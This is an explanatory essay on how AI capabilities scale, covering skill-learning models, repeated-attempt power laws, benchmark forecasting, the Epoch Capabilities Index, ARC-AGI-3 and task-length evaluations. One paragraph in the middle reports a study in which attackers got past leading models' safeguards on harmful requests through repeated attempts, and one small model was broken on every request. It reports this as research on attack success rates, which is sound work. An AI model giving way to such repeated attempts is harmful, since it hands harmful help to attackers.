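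In a simplified version of the proof, the overlap between a neuron and its target direction starts very small and grows at a rate proportional to its square. If the network finds the direction at time T, the overlap has only doubled by T/2, then grows to ten times its starting value by 90% of T and a hundred times by 99%, so nearly all the visible progress comes at the end.

The time a network takes to learn a component is inversely proportional to the component's strength. If the p-th component has strength p^(−β), the network learns it at a time proportional to p^β, and the error then drops by an amount proportional to p^(−2β). For β above one half, the total error falls as time to the power −(2β − 1)/β until the network runs out of neurons. With β = 0.8, that exponent is −0.75.

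The proof requires perpendicular directions, normally distributed inputs, and a class of functions whose learning starts with a long plateau. It also requires a wide range of strengths. Ren and colleagues point out that when strengths differ only by a constant factor, the learning times are too close together to produce a power law.

### Skills that take turns

In the quantization model, a network learns all its skills at once and finishes the common ones first. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an alternative in which the network learns skills one after another. They trained a network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task should have taken ten times as long to learn, but it took only twice as long, and the network began to improve rapidly on it just after mastering the common one. They call this the Domino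 effect.

The explanation lies in the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its error signal, so the network learns a rare skill slowly but independently of the others. Some other rules use only whether each parameter's signal is positive or negative, and change the parameter by a fixed amount. A common skill dominates the combined signal from all the skills, so it determines almost every sign. Once the network has learned that skill, its signal fades, and the next skill gets full-size steps however rare it is.

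In the idealised Domino model, each skill takes the same time to learn and starts when the previous one ends. The table compares the two models for α = 0.5.

| | Quantization model | Domino model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach skill k, relative to the first | k^1.5 | k |
| 10th skill | 32 times as long | 10 times as long |
| 1,000th skill | about 31,600 times as long | 1,000 times as long |
| Loss against training steps | power of −0.33 | power of −0.5 |
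| Loss against parameters | power of −0.5 | power of −0.5 |

Adam, the most commonly used optimizer, behaved partly like plain gradient descent and partly like the sign-only rule. On the 500-subtask puzzle, its best settings gave exponents between the two models' predictions. Learning time in the earlier timing experiment also fell between them, growing roughly as k^1.13, compared with k^1.4 in the quantization model and k in the Domino model.

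For language models, the Domino model predicts that loss falls with the same exponent for parameters and training steps, while the quantization model predicts a lower exponent for steps. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study originally reported 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for steps or data, but a replication that refitted the same results got 0.34 and 0.37. Liu and colleagues think the refitted figures are more in line with their Domino model, but they don't claim that it fully describes how loss falls.

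Both models give smooth totals because, in each, the k-th skill removes a fraction α/k of the remaining loss. In the quantization model, skills are learned at different times because their frequencies differ. In the Domino model, frequencies only determine the order, and competition between skills spreads the learning out over time. A better optimizer could then make learning the whole sequence much faster without making the total less smooth.

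### Looking for the skills in language models

Testing the theory on language models is much harder because nobody has a list of the skills that text requires. Michaud and colleagues began with the Pythia models' losses on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, as the theory predicts for a token that needs one skill. On most tokens it fell at several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens draw on many skills, but then almost any curve would fit. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, because the comparison used only one training run per model size.

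They then tried to find the skills directly. For each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, they computed how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss. They grouped tokens with similar patterns of effects, since predicting those tokens presumably uses the same mechanism inside the network. Many of the clusters made sense. In one, every token continued a numerical sequence, though the correct number varied.

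If the theory holds, cluster sizes should fall off as a power law with an exponent of −(1 + α), or about −1.08, given the α of 0.083 measured from the loss. The measured exponent was about −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and call the finding tentative. Their caution seems right, since the uncertainty is larger than the α they hoped to confirm. The same method gave −1.1 on the parity puzzle, where the true exponent was −1.4.

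Later work has found stronger evidence of sudden changes under a smooth loss, but not of the power law in skill frequencies. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split up the changes in loss during training and grouped examples whose losses moved together. On synthetic arithmetic and English text, they found groups of related examples with breakthroughs that did not show in the overall loss.

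An earlier paper, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), found the same contrast in the language model BERT. During one stretch of training of a modified version, performance on particular kinds of phrase changed sharply while the overall loss declined gradually. Standard BERT fit the averaging argument less well, because its ability to use short sequences of words seemed to improve at every sequence length at once. But researchers had saved fewer copies of the model at that stage, so several separate improvements may have looked like one.

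The evidence that models learn skills in a consistent order is stronger than the evidence that they learn them abruptly. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed nine models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters through training and recorded when each first passed a fixed accuracy on each of 91 small tasks. Copying came first, then simple string operations, with multistep arithmetic among the last. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81. This is direct evidence that thresholds differ between tasks in real language models, and that the differences are not just accidents of one training run. The consistency disappeared when the researchers defined success relative to each model's own best score. They also object that the quantization model treats skills as independent, whereas their composite tasks usually emerged after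 their components.

Even a real flip in performance can follow gradual changes inside the network. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that slowly build useful internal features while their performance stays poor, then suddenly master the whole task.

Researchers still use the quantization model to explain other results. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a language model design that can express more kinds of computation also benefits more from additional training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a law for training on limited text. In that setting, repeated passes over the same documents supply no new rare skills, so a larger network helps less. Both papers assume that skills are discrete, so neither independently tests that assumption.

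Minniti and colleagues have come closest to identifying the units in a trained network, though on a narrow problem. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to turn numerals into English number names. They then extracted candidate skills from saved copies of the network, and a model built from those skills reproduced much of the network's behaviour.

### Many attempts at the same problem

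A similar puzzle arises when a trained model gets many tries at each problem. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. With p = 0.1, it is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.5% after 50. Yet studies that averaged over many problems found a much slower decline, following a power law in k.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the spread of p across problems. A simple case shows how it works. Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

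∫ (1 − p)^k dp, from 0 to 1, which equals 1 / (k + 1).

Average failure falls to 10% after 9 attempts and to 1% after 99. The model will almost certainly solve a problem with p = 0.5 within ten attempts. Nearly all the failures after 99 attempts are on problems it hardly ever solves, and there are just enough of these that average failure follows a power law, even though failure on each problem falls exponentially.

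Whether average failure follows a power law depends only on the hardest problems. For large k, average failure over k attempts falls as k^−b if the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this condition is sufficient and, under mild technical assumptions, also necessary. (Their theorems use the negative logarithm of average success, which almost equals the failure rate when failure is rare.) An even spread of success rates has b = 1. With b = 0.5, more problems have success rates near zero, and halving the failure rate takes four times as many attempts. If every success rate is at least 10%, there is no power law, because average failure is at most 0.9^k, which falls faster than any power of k.

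Here the spread comes from data. Schaeffer and colleagues examined the Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and several leading AI systems on 159 harmful requests, where success meant getting past the system's safeguards. On each problem or request, failure fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Where average failure followed a power law, the measured success rates had the required pile-up near zero. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, was the exception. Attackers got past its safeguards on every request within the attempts allowed, so it had no such pile-up, and its average failure fell faster than any power law. The same explanation covers both the power law and the exception, which makes this the best-tested example in the section.

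This example varies the number of attempts, though, while the model's capability stays fixed. A problem with success rate p is typically solved after about 1/p attempts, and that number acts as its threshold. The measure also counts a problem as solved when one answer in a thousand is right, which helps only a user who can identify the right answer.

### From loss to usefulness

All the loss results weight a skill by how often text requires it, but an employer would weight skills differently. Suppose that, in the example with α = 0.5, the 1,000th skill carried 40% of the economic value of the whole list. When a network learned it, the remaining loss would fall by one part in 2,000, while the network's share of that value would rise by 40 percentage points. The loss curve would stay just as smooth. None of these studies measured what a skill is worth, so they don't show whether valuable skills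 are as spread out in the order of learning as common ones.

A modest fall in loss can also reflect many new skills. In the quantization model, a network with ten times the parameters learns ten times as many skills, say 10,000 instead of 1,000. At Pythia's exponent of 0.083, its loss would be only 17% lower.

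## What benchmarks show about single tasks and averages

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an agreed scoring method. Developers run the same benchmarks on successive models, so the results show how scores on single tasks and averages over many tasks change as models improve. These results are also the main evidence in a long dispute over whether AI abilities appear suddenly.

### Sudden gains and how to score them

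In 2022, Jason Wei and others reported tasks on which smaller language models did no better than guessing while larger ones did well. Some of the tasks came from BIG-bench, a large collection with contributions from researchers in many fields. Wei and his co-authors called such abilities emergent and unpredictable. Rylan Schaeffer and others replied in 2023 that the sudden gains could come from how the tasks were scored.

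Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. As p rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, the score goes from 11% to 35%, 60% and 90%. Giving credit for each correct token would show only steady improvement over the same range.

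The same formula also implies that tasks differing only in answer length flip at different capability levels, even if nothing inside the model improves abruptly. A model reaches 50% on answers of L tokens when p^L = 0.5. This happens at a per-token accuracy p of 50% for one token, 93.3% for ten and 99.3% for a hundred, so going from ten tokens to a hundred requires the per-token error rate to fall about tenfold.

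Changing the scoring does not remove every sudden gain. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some breakthroughs stayed "stubbornly emergent" under other metrics. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. For many users, the all-or-nothing score is the right one, since a program with one wrong character may not run. The dispute matters more for predicting a particular task than for the averaging argument, which allows for sudden flips in single tasks.

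### Forecasting one task

In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) tested whether model performance is predictable, using 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models in six families on 313 tasks. They hid some of the results at random and trained a small neural network to predict them from the model family, the model's size, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. The typical error was under 5 points on a 100-point scale. The predictions explained more than 95% of the variation in scores overall, and 94% on the tasks that Wei and others had listed as emergent.

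Predicting results hidden at random is easier than forecasting, because the network had often seen the same model on the same task with a different number of worked examples. One family of arithmetic tasks known for sudden gains was among the most predictable. Ye and colleagues suggest this is probably because the sudden gain had already appeared in similar records. When they hid all of a model family's results on a set of tasks, the share of variation the network explained fell to 86%. Larger models were also harder to predict than smaller ones, which is a drawback because people usually want predictions about the next model.

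Forecasters who use small models to predict the performance of large ones often assume that accuracy on a task follows a straight line after a simple transformation of the model's loss. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had used this method and found a close fit on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance fell as models improved, rose and then fell, showed no trend, was too noisy to read, or improved suddenly.

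The other 61% of tasks did not all flip suddenly. Some of the irregularity is noise, which averaging removes whether or not there are thresholds. Tasks on which better models do worse don't fit the threshold account, because A(c) can only rise. Lourie and colleagues also count a smooth S-shaped curve as a breakthrough, because its flat start gives forecasters no trend to extrapolate. Their 39% is the share of tasks that one simple law could predict, so the share that improve gradually may be higher.

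The result also depends on how the experiment is set up. Two research groups tested models on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. One group's results followed a regular pattern while the other's rose and fell, though their setups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that loss tracks capability well as long as the training data stays the same. Loss can therefore serve as c for models trained on the same data, but it is a poor scale for comparing models from different companies.

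More flexible methods do better. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on the records of 144 training runs, each tested on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network used the accuracies from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model assigned to 256,000 individual tokens to forecast the later accuracies. Its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped law, even though the researchers gave that law the true later loss values, which a real forecaster would not have.

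The network's error varied widely around the average. It missed by only 0.5 points on HellaSwag, where the model picks the sensible ending to a passage, but by 5.3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Guessing each task's average accuracy from past runs would have missed by 6.6 points on HellaSwag and 7.0 on BoolQ, so the network's extra information helped very little on BoolQ.

Hu and colleagues trained their forecaster on models with at most a billion parameters and tested it on models with up to 12 billion, all far smaller than the leading commercial systems. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that researchers had not tested earlier forecasting laws on graduate-level science or olympiad programming, where a sudden gain would matter much more than on BoolQ. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) adds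 that training on material similar to the test can make performance look more predictable than it would otherwise be.

### How much averaging helps

Researchers often state that averages are easier to predict, but surprisingly few studies compare forecast errors directly. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports earlier findings that averages over tasks are more predictable than many single-task accuracies. It also warns that accuracy on a single task can vary considerably from one saved copy of a model to the next, especially in small models. Hu and colleagues also describe averages as smooth, but they measured forecast errors only for single tasks.

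*EdgeBench*, whose 134-task average was much smoother than its single tasks, did forecast the average. It fitted its curve to the first 6.5 hours of work and predicted the remaining 5.5. The typical error was below one point for all five models, but the forecast was easy because the scores had nearly levelled off by then. Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 3.2 points between hours 6 and 12, so a forecast of no change would not have missed by much either. *EdgeBench* gives no matching forecast for single tasks.

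Simple statistics show how much averaging ought to help. Suppose a forecaster predicts 66 tasks and typically misses each by 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the forecast of the average typically misses by

3.5 / √66 = 0.43 points.

Now suppose that a quarter of the variance in these errors comes from a cause that affects every task equally, such as a better training method. The typical error for the average is then

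3.5 × √(0.25 + 0.75/66) = 1.8 points,

and no number of extra tasks can bring it below 1.75. Averaging removes the part of the error that is peculiar to each task. It does nothing about a change that lifts all the tasks at once, which is the change that people who expect a jump have in mind. A good record of forecasting averages is therefore only as reassuring as the period it comes from, since a period without any such change would produce a good record whether or not one was coming.

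### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark stops being informative once models score near 100% on it, often within months or a few years of its release. Measuring progress over longer periods means joining old benchmarks to new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a method for this, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

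score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The benchmark's slope, α, reflects how widely its problems vary in difficulty. A score rises from 10% to 90% over 4.4/α units of capability, so a steep slope means the problems are nearly equal in difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. At that pace, the rise takes eight years on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and one year on a benchmark with a slope of 8.

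The computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the published scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The missing scores matter little as long as enough models have been tested on several benchmarks each. If model X beats model Y on the tests they share, and Y beats Z on others, the method can compare X with Z. The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so the published index fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

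On this scale, progress looks steady. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. Their release itself raised the best score by several points. The 12 later advances that Epoch AI lists, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, each added between 0.3 and 6.0 points. The largest, from o1-mini to o1, equaled only about five months of progress at the average rate.

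### Whether the method creates the smoothness

Part of this steadiness could come from the method. If each new generation of models takes some benchmark from near zero to near 100%, the fit can give that benchmark a steep slope, so that a small rise in capability accounts for the large rise in score. The straightness of the trend also depends on the assumed S-shape.

But a steep slope can explain a jump only when a model improves a lot on one benchmark and a little on the others. If a new model suddenly did much better on many benchmarks of different difficulty, and older models had already established their slopes, its capability score would have to jump too. The method also doesn't use release dates or computing power, so nothing in it pushes the trend over time towards a straight line.

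The index can at least show changes in the speed of progress. Epoch AI found that progress rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, though it warns that the earliest estimates are uncertain. Ho and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of trials, on average, when the data contained none. The simulated data were generated from the method's own assumptions, which may not hold for real benchmarks.

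Small jumps would be hard to see. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.33 to 165.76, a margin of about three points either way, which is about two and a half months of progress. A very large jump would be hard to measure. If a model answered almost every question on every benchmark correctly, its scores would show that it was well above them all, but not how far above. The index couldn't measure the jump until someone wrote harder problems.

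A single number describes each model fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit explained 81% of the variation on average. But the errors have a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, and several did worse than predicted on a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. Two systems with the same c can therefore differ in which tasks they can do, which is inconsistent with the threshold picture.

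The index estimates c, not the aggregate, A(c). A steady trend in the index therefore supports premise 4, that capability advances in small steps, but it provides little evidence about premise 2, because c can rise steadily even if many tasks flip together at the next level.

### One benchmark and the index in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games designed to measure how efficiently an AI system learns to act in unfamiliar surroundings. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up. Over the same months, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 158.55, for GPT-5.4 Pro, to 167, according to Epoch AI's September page on GPT-6 Astra. That is about 17 points a year, only slightly faster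 than usual.

The table shows three models on both scales. The ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Opus 5 comes from the foundation's July report on that model.

| Model | Release, 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 154.98 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 161.59 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 167 | 62.7% |

ARC-AGI-3 scores are averages over many games with several levels each, so their fast rise does not show a single task flipping. An average like this could still rise fast if its levels have thresholds close together.

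Ho and colleagues' formula gives a rough check on whether the two columns conflict. Going from 0.50% to 62.7% raises the logarithm of the odds of success by 5.8. The index rose by 12 points between the same two models, so a slope of 0.48 per index point would account for the whole gain. A benchmark with that slope goes from 10% to 90% over 9 index points, which takes about eight months if the index rises 14 points a year. The same curve predicts 11% for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30%. The prediction would match if the model's index score were 2.6 points higher, which is within Epoch AI's 90% interval because that extends 3.1 points higher. This is a weak test because it uses only three models, but the rapid rise on ARC-AGI-3 can be explained without a jump in capability.

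### Scores that move while the model stays the same

Benchmark scores depend partly on the harness, the software that passes problems to the model, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, against 62.7% with the standard one. Changing the harness raised the score by about 37 points with c held fixed, more than half the gain on the standard harness since March. Critics objected that other developers had no access to the non-standard harness.

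In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) made a similar claim about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other condensed long histories so that they still fit in its context window. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings. This is a company's account of its own product, but it illustrates how a change outside the model can make several tasks flip together.

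Correcting a benchmark's problems also changes its scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published in June 2026, revises a set of very hard mathematics problems after a review that addressed errors in 42% of the wider FrontierMath collection. The top tier now has 43 problems instead of 50, so each is worth 2.3 percentage points. Wrong answer keys also keep even a perfect system from scoring 100%, which makes progress near the top look slower than it is.

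Any one of these changes affects the index less because the index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks. But Epoch AI requires only four benchmark scores per model, so a single unusual result can still matter for a model that few people have tested. Epoch AI also refits all the index scores whenever it adds data, which can shift earlier ones by a few points, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index.

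### Why benchmark thresholds cluster

People who build benchmarks want problems that current models fail. Problems that every model solves are useless for comparing them, and so are problems that no model will solve for decades. The *EdgeBench* researchers looked for tasks on which an agent could keep improving as it worked, but no current agent could reach the maximum score. Ye and colleagues dropped BIG-bench tasks on which every model scored zero.

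Filters like these select tasks with similar thresholds, even when thresholds across all tasks vary widely. Suppose tasks follow the earlier bell curve with s = 2, capability rises by one unit a year, and the best system can now do half of all tasks. A benchmark builder removes the tasks that this system can already do and those more than two years ahead. Over the first year, the best score on the benchmark rises from 0 to 56%, while the share of all tasks that the best system can do rises from 50% to 69%. After two years, the figures are 100% and 84%. The rapid rise of a new benchmark is therefore poor evidence that AI is about to master everything else at the same speed.

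Comparing across benchmarks introduces the opposite bias. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 is 2.65 units above the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning, and the hardest benchmarks lie above GPT-5. At 0.55 units a year, the range covers at least 4.8 years of progress. This spread supports premise 2 less than it seems to, since builders kept writing harder tests because models kept passing the old ones. If builders always aim just above the current best model, benchmark difficulties will spread out as fast as models improve, even if most paid work sits at a single level of difficulty that no benchmark samples.

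A benchmark average also has arbitrary weights. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence on their results. Their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and they say that benchmarks are far from covering all economically useful tasks. So benchmarks can show that tasks differ in difficulty and that leading models have recently improved in fairly small steps. To estimate how thresholds are spread across work as a whole, researchers need to sample tasks from that work, including tasks that models already do easily and tasks that nobody expects them to do soon.

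## What evaluations of paid work show

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, from the MIT FutureTech research group, is by its own account the broadest test so far of AI on realistic tasks from paid work. A crashing wave means AI goes quickly from almost always failing to almost always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks, while a rising tide means it improves gradually on many tasks at once. The researchers collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers and concluded that progress looks like a rising tide.

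The metaphor does not separate how sharply a single task flips from how widely thresholds vary across tasks. The study measures neither directly. Its main evidence is how AI's success rate changes with the time a task takes a person.

### Sixty thousand ratings

The researchers started with the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. GPT-4 selected 11,768 on which a language model might save at least a tenth of the working time, which removed most purely physical work. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, called instances, of about 150 words each. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 12,078 instances. The MIT sample covers nearly all US occupations, while the closest earlier study, GDPval (2025), compared AI output with human work in 44.

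Five models, drawn from 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each instance in at most 700 words. A person with at least six months' experience in the occupation then scored all five answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them. A score of 7 means the answer meets the minimum requirements without edits, 8 means it matches an average worker's, and 9 means it is better than an average worker's. The study counts 7 or more as success, and 60% of answers met that standard. Of all answers, 49.7% scored at least 8 and 27% scored 9.

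Longer tasks were only slightly harder. The fitted curve is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes the task takes a person).

A model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of a given length succeeds on about 53% of tasks ten times as long. For the leading models of mid-2024, the estimated success rate falls from 67% on tasks of about six minutes to 44% on tasks of about five days.

The slope differs between the 22 job families in O\*NET. These seven show the range.

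| Job family | Ratings | Success | Slope per tenfold length | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 1,770 | 65.5% | −0.39 | 0.11 |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | −0.29 | 0.06 |
| Management | 6,510 | 56.0% | −0.28 | 0.06 |
| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 63.9% | −0.14 | 0.07 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 5,235 | 64.9% | −0.06 | 0.07 |
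| Installation, maintenance and repair | 920 | 69.0% | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | 0.07 | 0.20 |

In 11 of the 22 families, the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For some of them, this is mostly due to a lack of data. The legal estimate is based on 600 ratings and is so uncertain that the true slope could easily be −0.27. Healthcare has nearly nine times as many ratings, so its flat curve is stronger evidence of a slope near zero.

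The design of the survey could have flattened the curve. Answers were limited to 700 words, but a week of work normally produces more, so the long tasks may be less demanding than their stated lengths suggest. The researchers reply that 84% of answers stayed below 600 words, so the limit seldom mattered. That doesn't show that a short answer can replace a week's work. *Rising Tides*, a blog post drafted with AI assistance about an earlier version of the study, suggests that raters may have grown tired or graded long tasks generously, but gives no evidence that they did.

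Mistakes by raters would also flatten the curve. If raters rejected a fifth of good answers and accepted a fifth of bad ones, measured success would always stay between 20% and 80%, and any real difference between short and long tasks would shrink by 40%. The researchers think such noise is unlikely to bias their results much. The order in which raters saw the answers also seems to have had some effect. The slope was −0.36 when the order was fixed and −0.24 when it was random, though both are shallow.

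### How the curve moved

Newer models did better than older ones of similar size by about the same amount at every task length. The slope of performance against task length was −0.27 for leading models released in 2023 and 2024 and −0.28 for those released in 2025.

Model size, by contrast, helped more on short tasks than on long ones. Models with more than 100 billion parameters had odds of success about 56% higher than smaller models on ten-minute tasks, but only about 30% higher on tasks of 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. The researchers suggest that models may need extra training in how to combine the parts of a long task.

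Among leading models, the log-odds of success rose by 0.41 a year. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, success rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. A fixed rise in log-odds adds the most percentage points when success is near 50%. At this pace, a group of tasks with 50% success would gain about 10 points in a year, while one with 90% would gain fewer than 4. Going from 10% to 90% would take nearly 11 years.

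The study also reports that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This describes the same progress as the other figure, though it sounds much faster. When the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat, raising it slightly moves the point where it crosses 60% to much longer tasks. If the curve were completely flat, a tiny improvement would give a doubling time close to zero. For this reason the researchers prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

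*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* projects success rates of 88% to 97% on most of its tasks by 2030 if the trend continues. At the standard of an average worker, the range is 85% to 96%. The researchers treat these figures as an upper bound because computing power may not keep growing as fast as it has. The projection also depends on an assumed S-shaped curve, and this assumption matters most near 100%, where there is little data so far.

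The instances are easier than the jobs they come from in that each contains all the information needed, whereas an employee often has to find it in files, in software or by asking colleagues. The study excludes tasks that depend on repeated exchanges with other people unless a short description can replace those exchanges. Matthias Mertens, the lead author, told Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, that a success rate does not mean that the same share of tasks can or should be automated today. The screening also removed tasks that GPT-4 classified as having no use for a language model. The sample therefore provides little evidence about the hardest thresholds, and thresholds probably vary more across all work than within the sample.

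### METR's steeper curve

METR, a research non-profit, studies the same relationship with software tasks and finds that success falls much faster as tasks get longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes its method. To measure a task's length, METR times engineers attempting it and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the 228 tasks, it uses an expert's estimate instead. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and a program checks the results.

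A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting the curve

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and β sets how fast success falls with length. A task ten times as long has log-odds of success lower by 2.3 × β. In a research note from March 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its figures imply that the same model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about an hour and ten minutes. That makes β about 0.6, a slope of −1.4 per tenfold length. METR's plot of horizons ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, and none of the tasks behind it is longer than 30 hours.

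The MIT researchers re-estimated the slope from METR's published data and got −1.08, four times as steep as their own. With that slope, a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of a given length succeeds on about 34% of tasks ten times as long.

Several factors could explain why the MIT curve is flatter than METR's. METR's tasks include some that take a person only seconds, but leaving out the shortest changed the slope only to −0.99. Combining 41 models of different quality could have flattened the MIT curve, but the curves for single models were mostly just as flat. Errors in the reported task lengths would also flatten it, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap. METR's check suggests that researchers are typically off by about a factor of two when they estimate a task's length without timing anyone. The MIT raters may have been less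 careful, but probably not by that much.

The MIT researchers think the more important explanation is that the tasks differ in kind. METR's are mostly well-defined technical problems with a checkable answer, while theirs are open-ended and cover many kinds of knowledge. In the MIT results by job family, computer and mathematical work has a slope of −0.29, so subject matter alone can't explain the gap. The form of the task and the way it is scored probably matter more, since a program with one fatal bug fails METR's automatic check, but a manager might accept a report with one weak paragraph.

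In January 2026, METR (2026) had already warned against applying its time horizons elsewhere, writing that horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. It also wrote that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs, a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed. If price is a fair guide to working time, the curve of success against job length is also flat for these software jobs.

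The steepness of METR's own curve is also uncertain. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the whole fitted curve shallower. To test this effect, METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. These figures imply a slope steeper than −2.

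Even with a slope between −1.4 and −2.5, success on tasks of a given length rises slowly. If horizons double every four months, the average success rate at that length takes two to three and a half years to go from 10% to 90%. METR's results look like a crashing wave only in comparison with the MIT results.

### If length alone set the threshold

A simple illustration shows what a true crashing wave would look like. Suppose that thresholds are perfectly sharp, that they depend only on how long a task takes a person, and that the horizon doubles every four months. A model then does every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The time needed to get from tasks of length a to tasks of length b is

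4 months × log₂(b / a).

| Task lengths | Longest ÷ shortest | Time for all of them to flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 hours | 10 | 13 months |
| 30 minutes to 25 hours | 50 | 23 months |
| 1 minute to 1 week (168 hours) | 10,080 | 53 months |

Most tasks in the MIT sample take between 1 and 10 hours, and the middle 80% take between 30 minutes and 25 hours. In this imaginary world, someone whose tasks all take between 1 and 10 hours would see AI go from doing none of them to all of them in 13 months. Going from one-minute tasks to week-long tasks would take almost four and a half years, because task length doubles about 13 times over that range.

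If success depended on a sharp cutoff in task length, then when the horizon stood at three hours, models would have succeeded on all one-hour tasks and no ten-hour tasks. The fitted MIT curve instead gives success rates of 63% and 57%. Either the thresholds are gradual, or they depend mostly on things other than length.

Tasks of equal length differ widely in difficulty, even in METR's collection. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated each task's difficulty from which models succeeded on it, and found that a sizeable share of tasks were as hard as typical tasks 22 times as long. In the illustration, such a task would flip about 18 months later than a typical task of its length. Some of this variation comes from errors in the recorded human times, which Moss treated as exact. Still, if difficulty varies this much, a task's length alone would be a poor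 predictor of when it will flip.

### Two explanations for a flat curve

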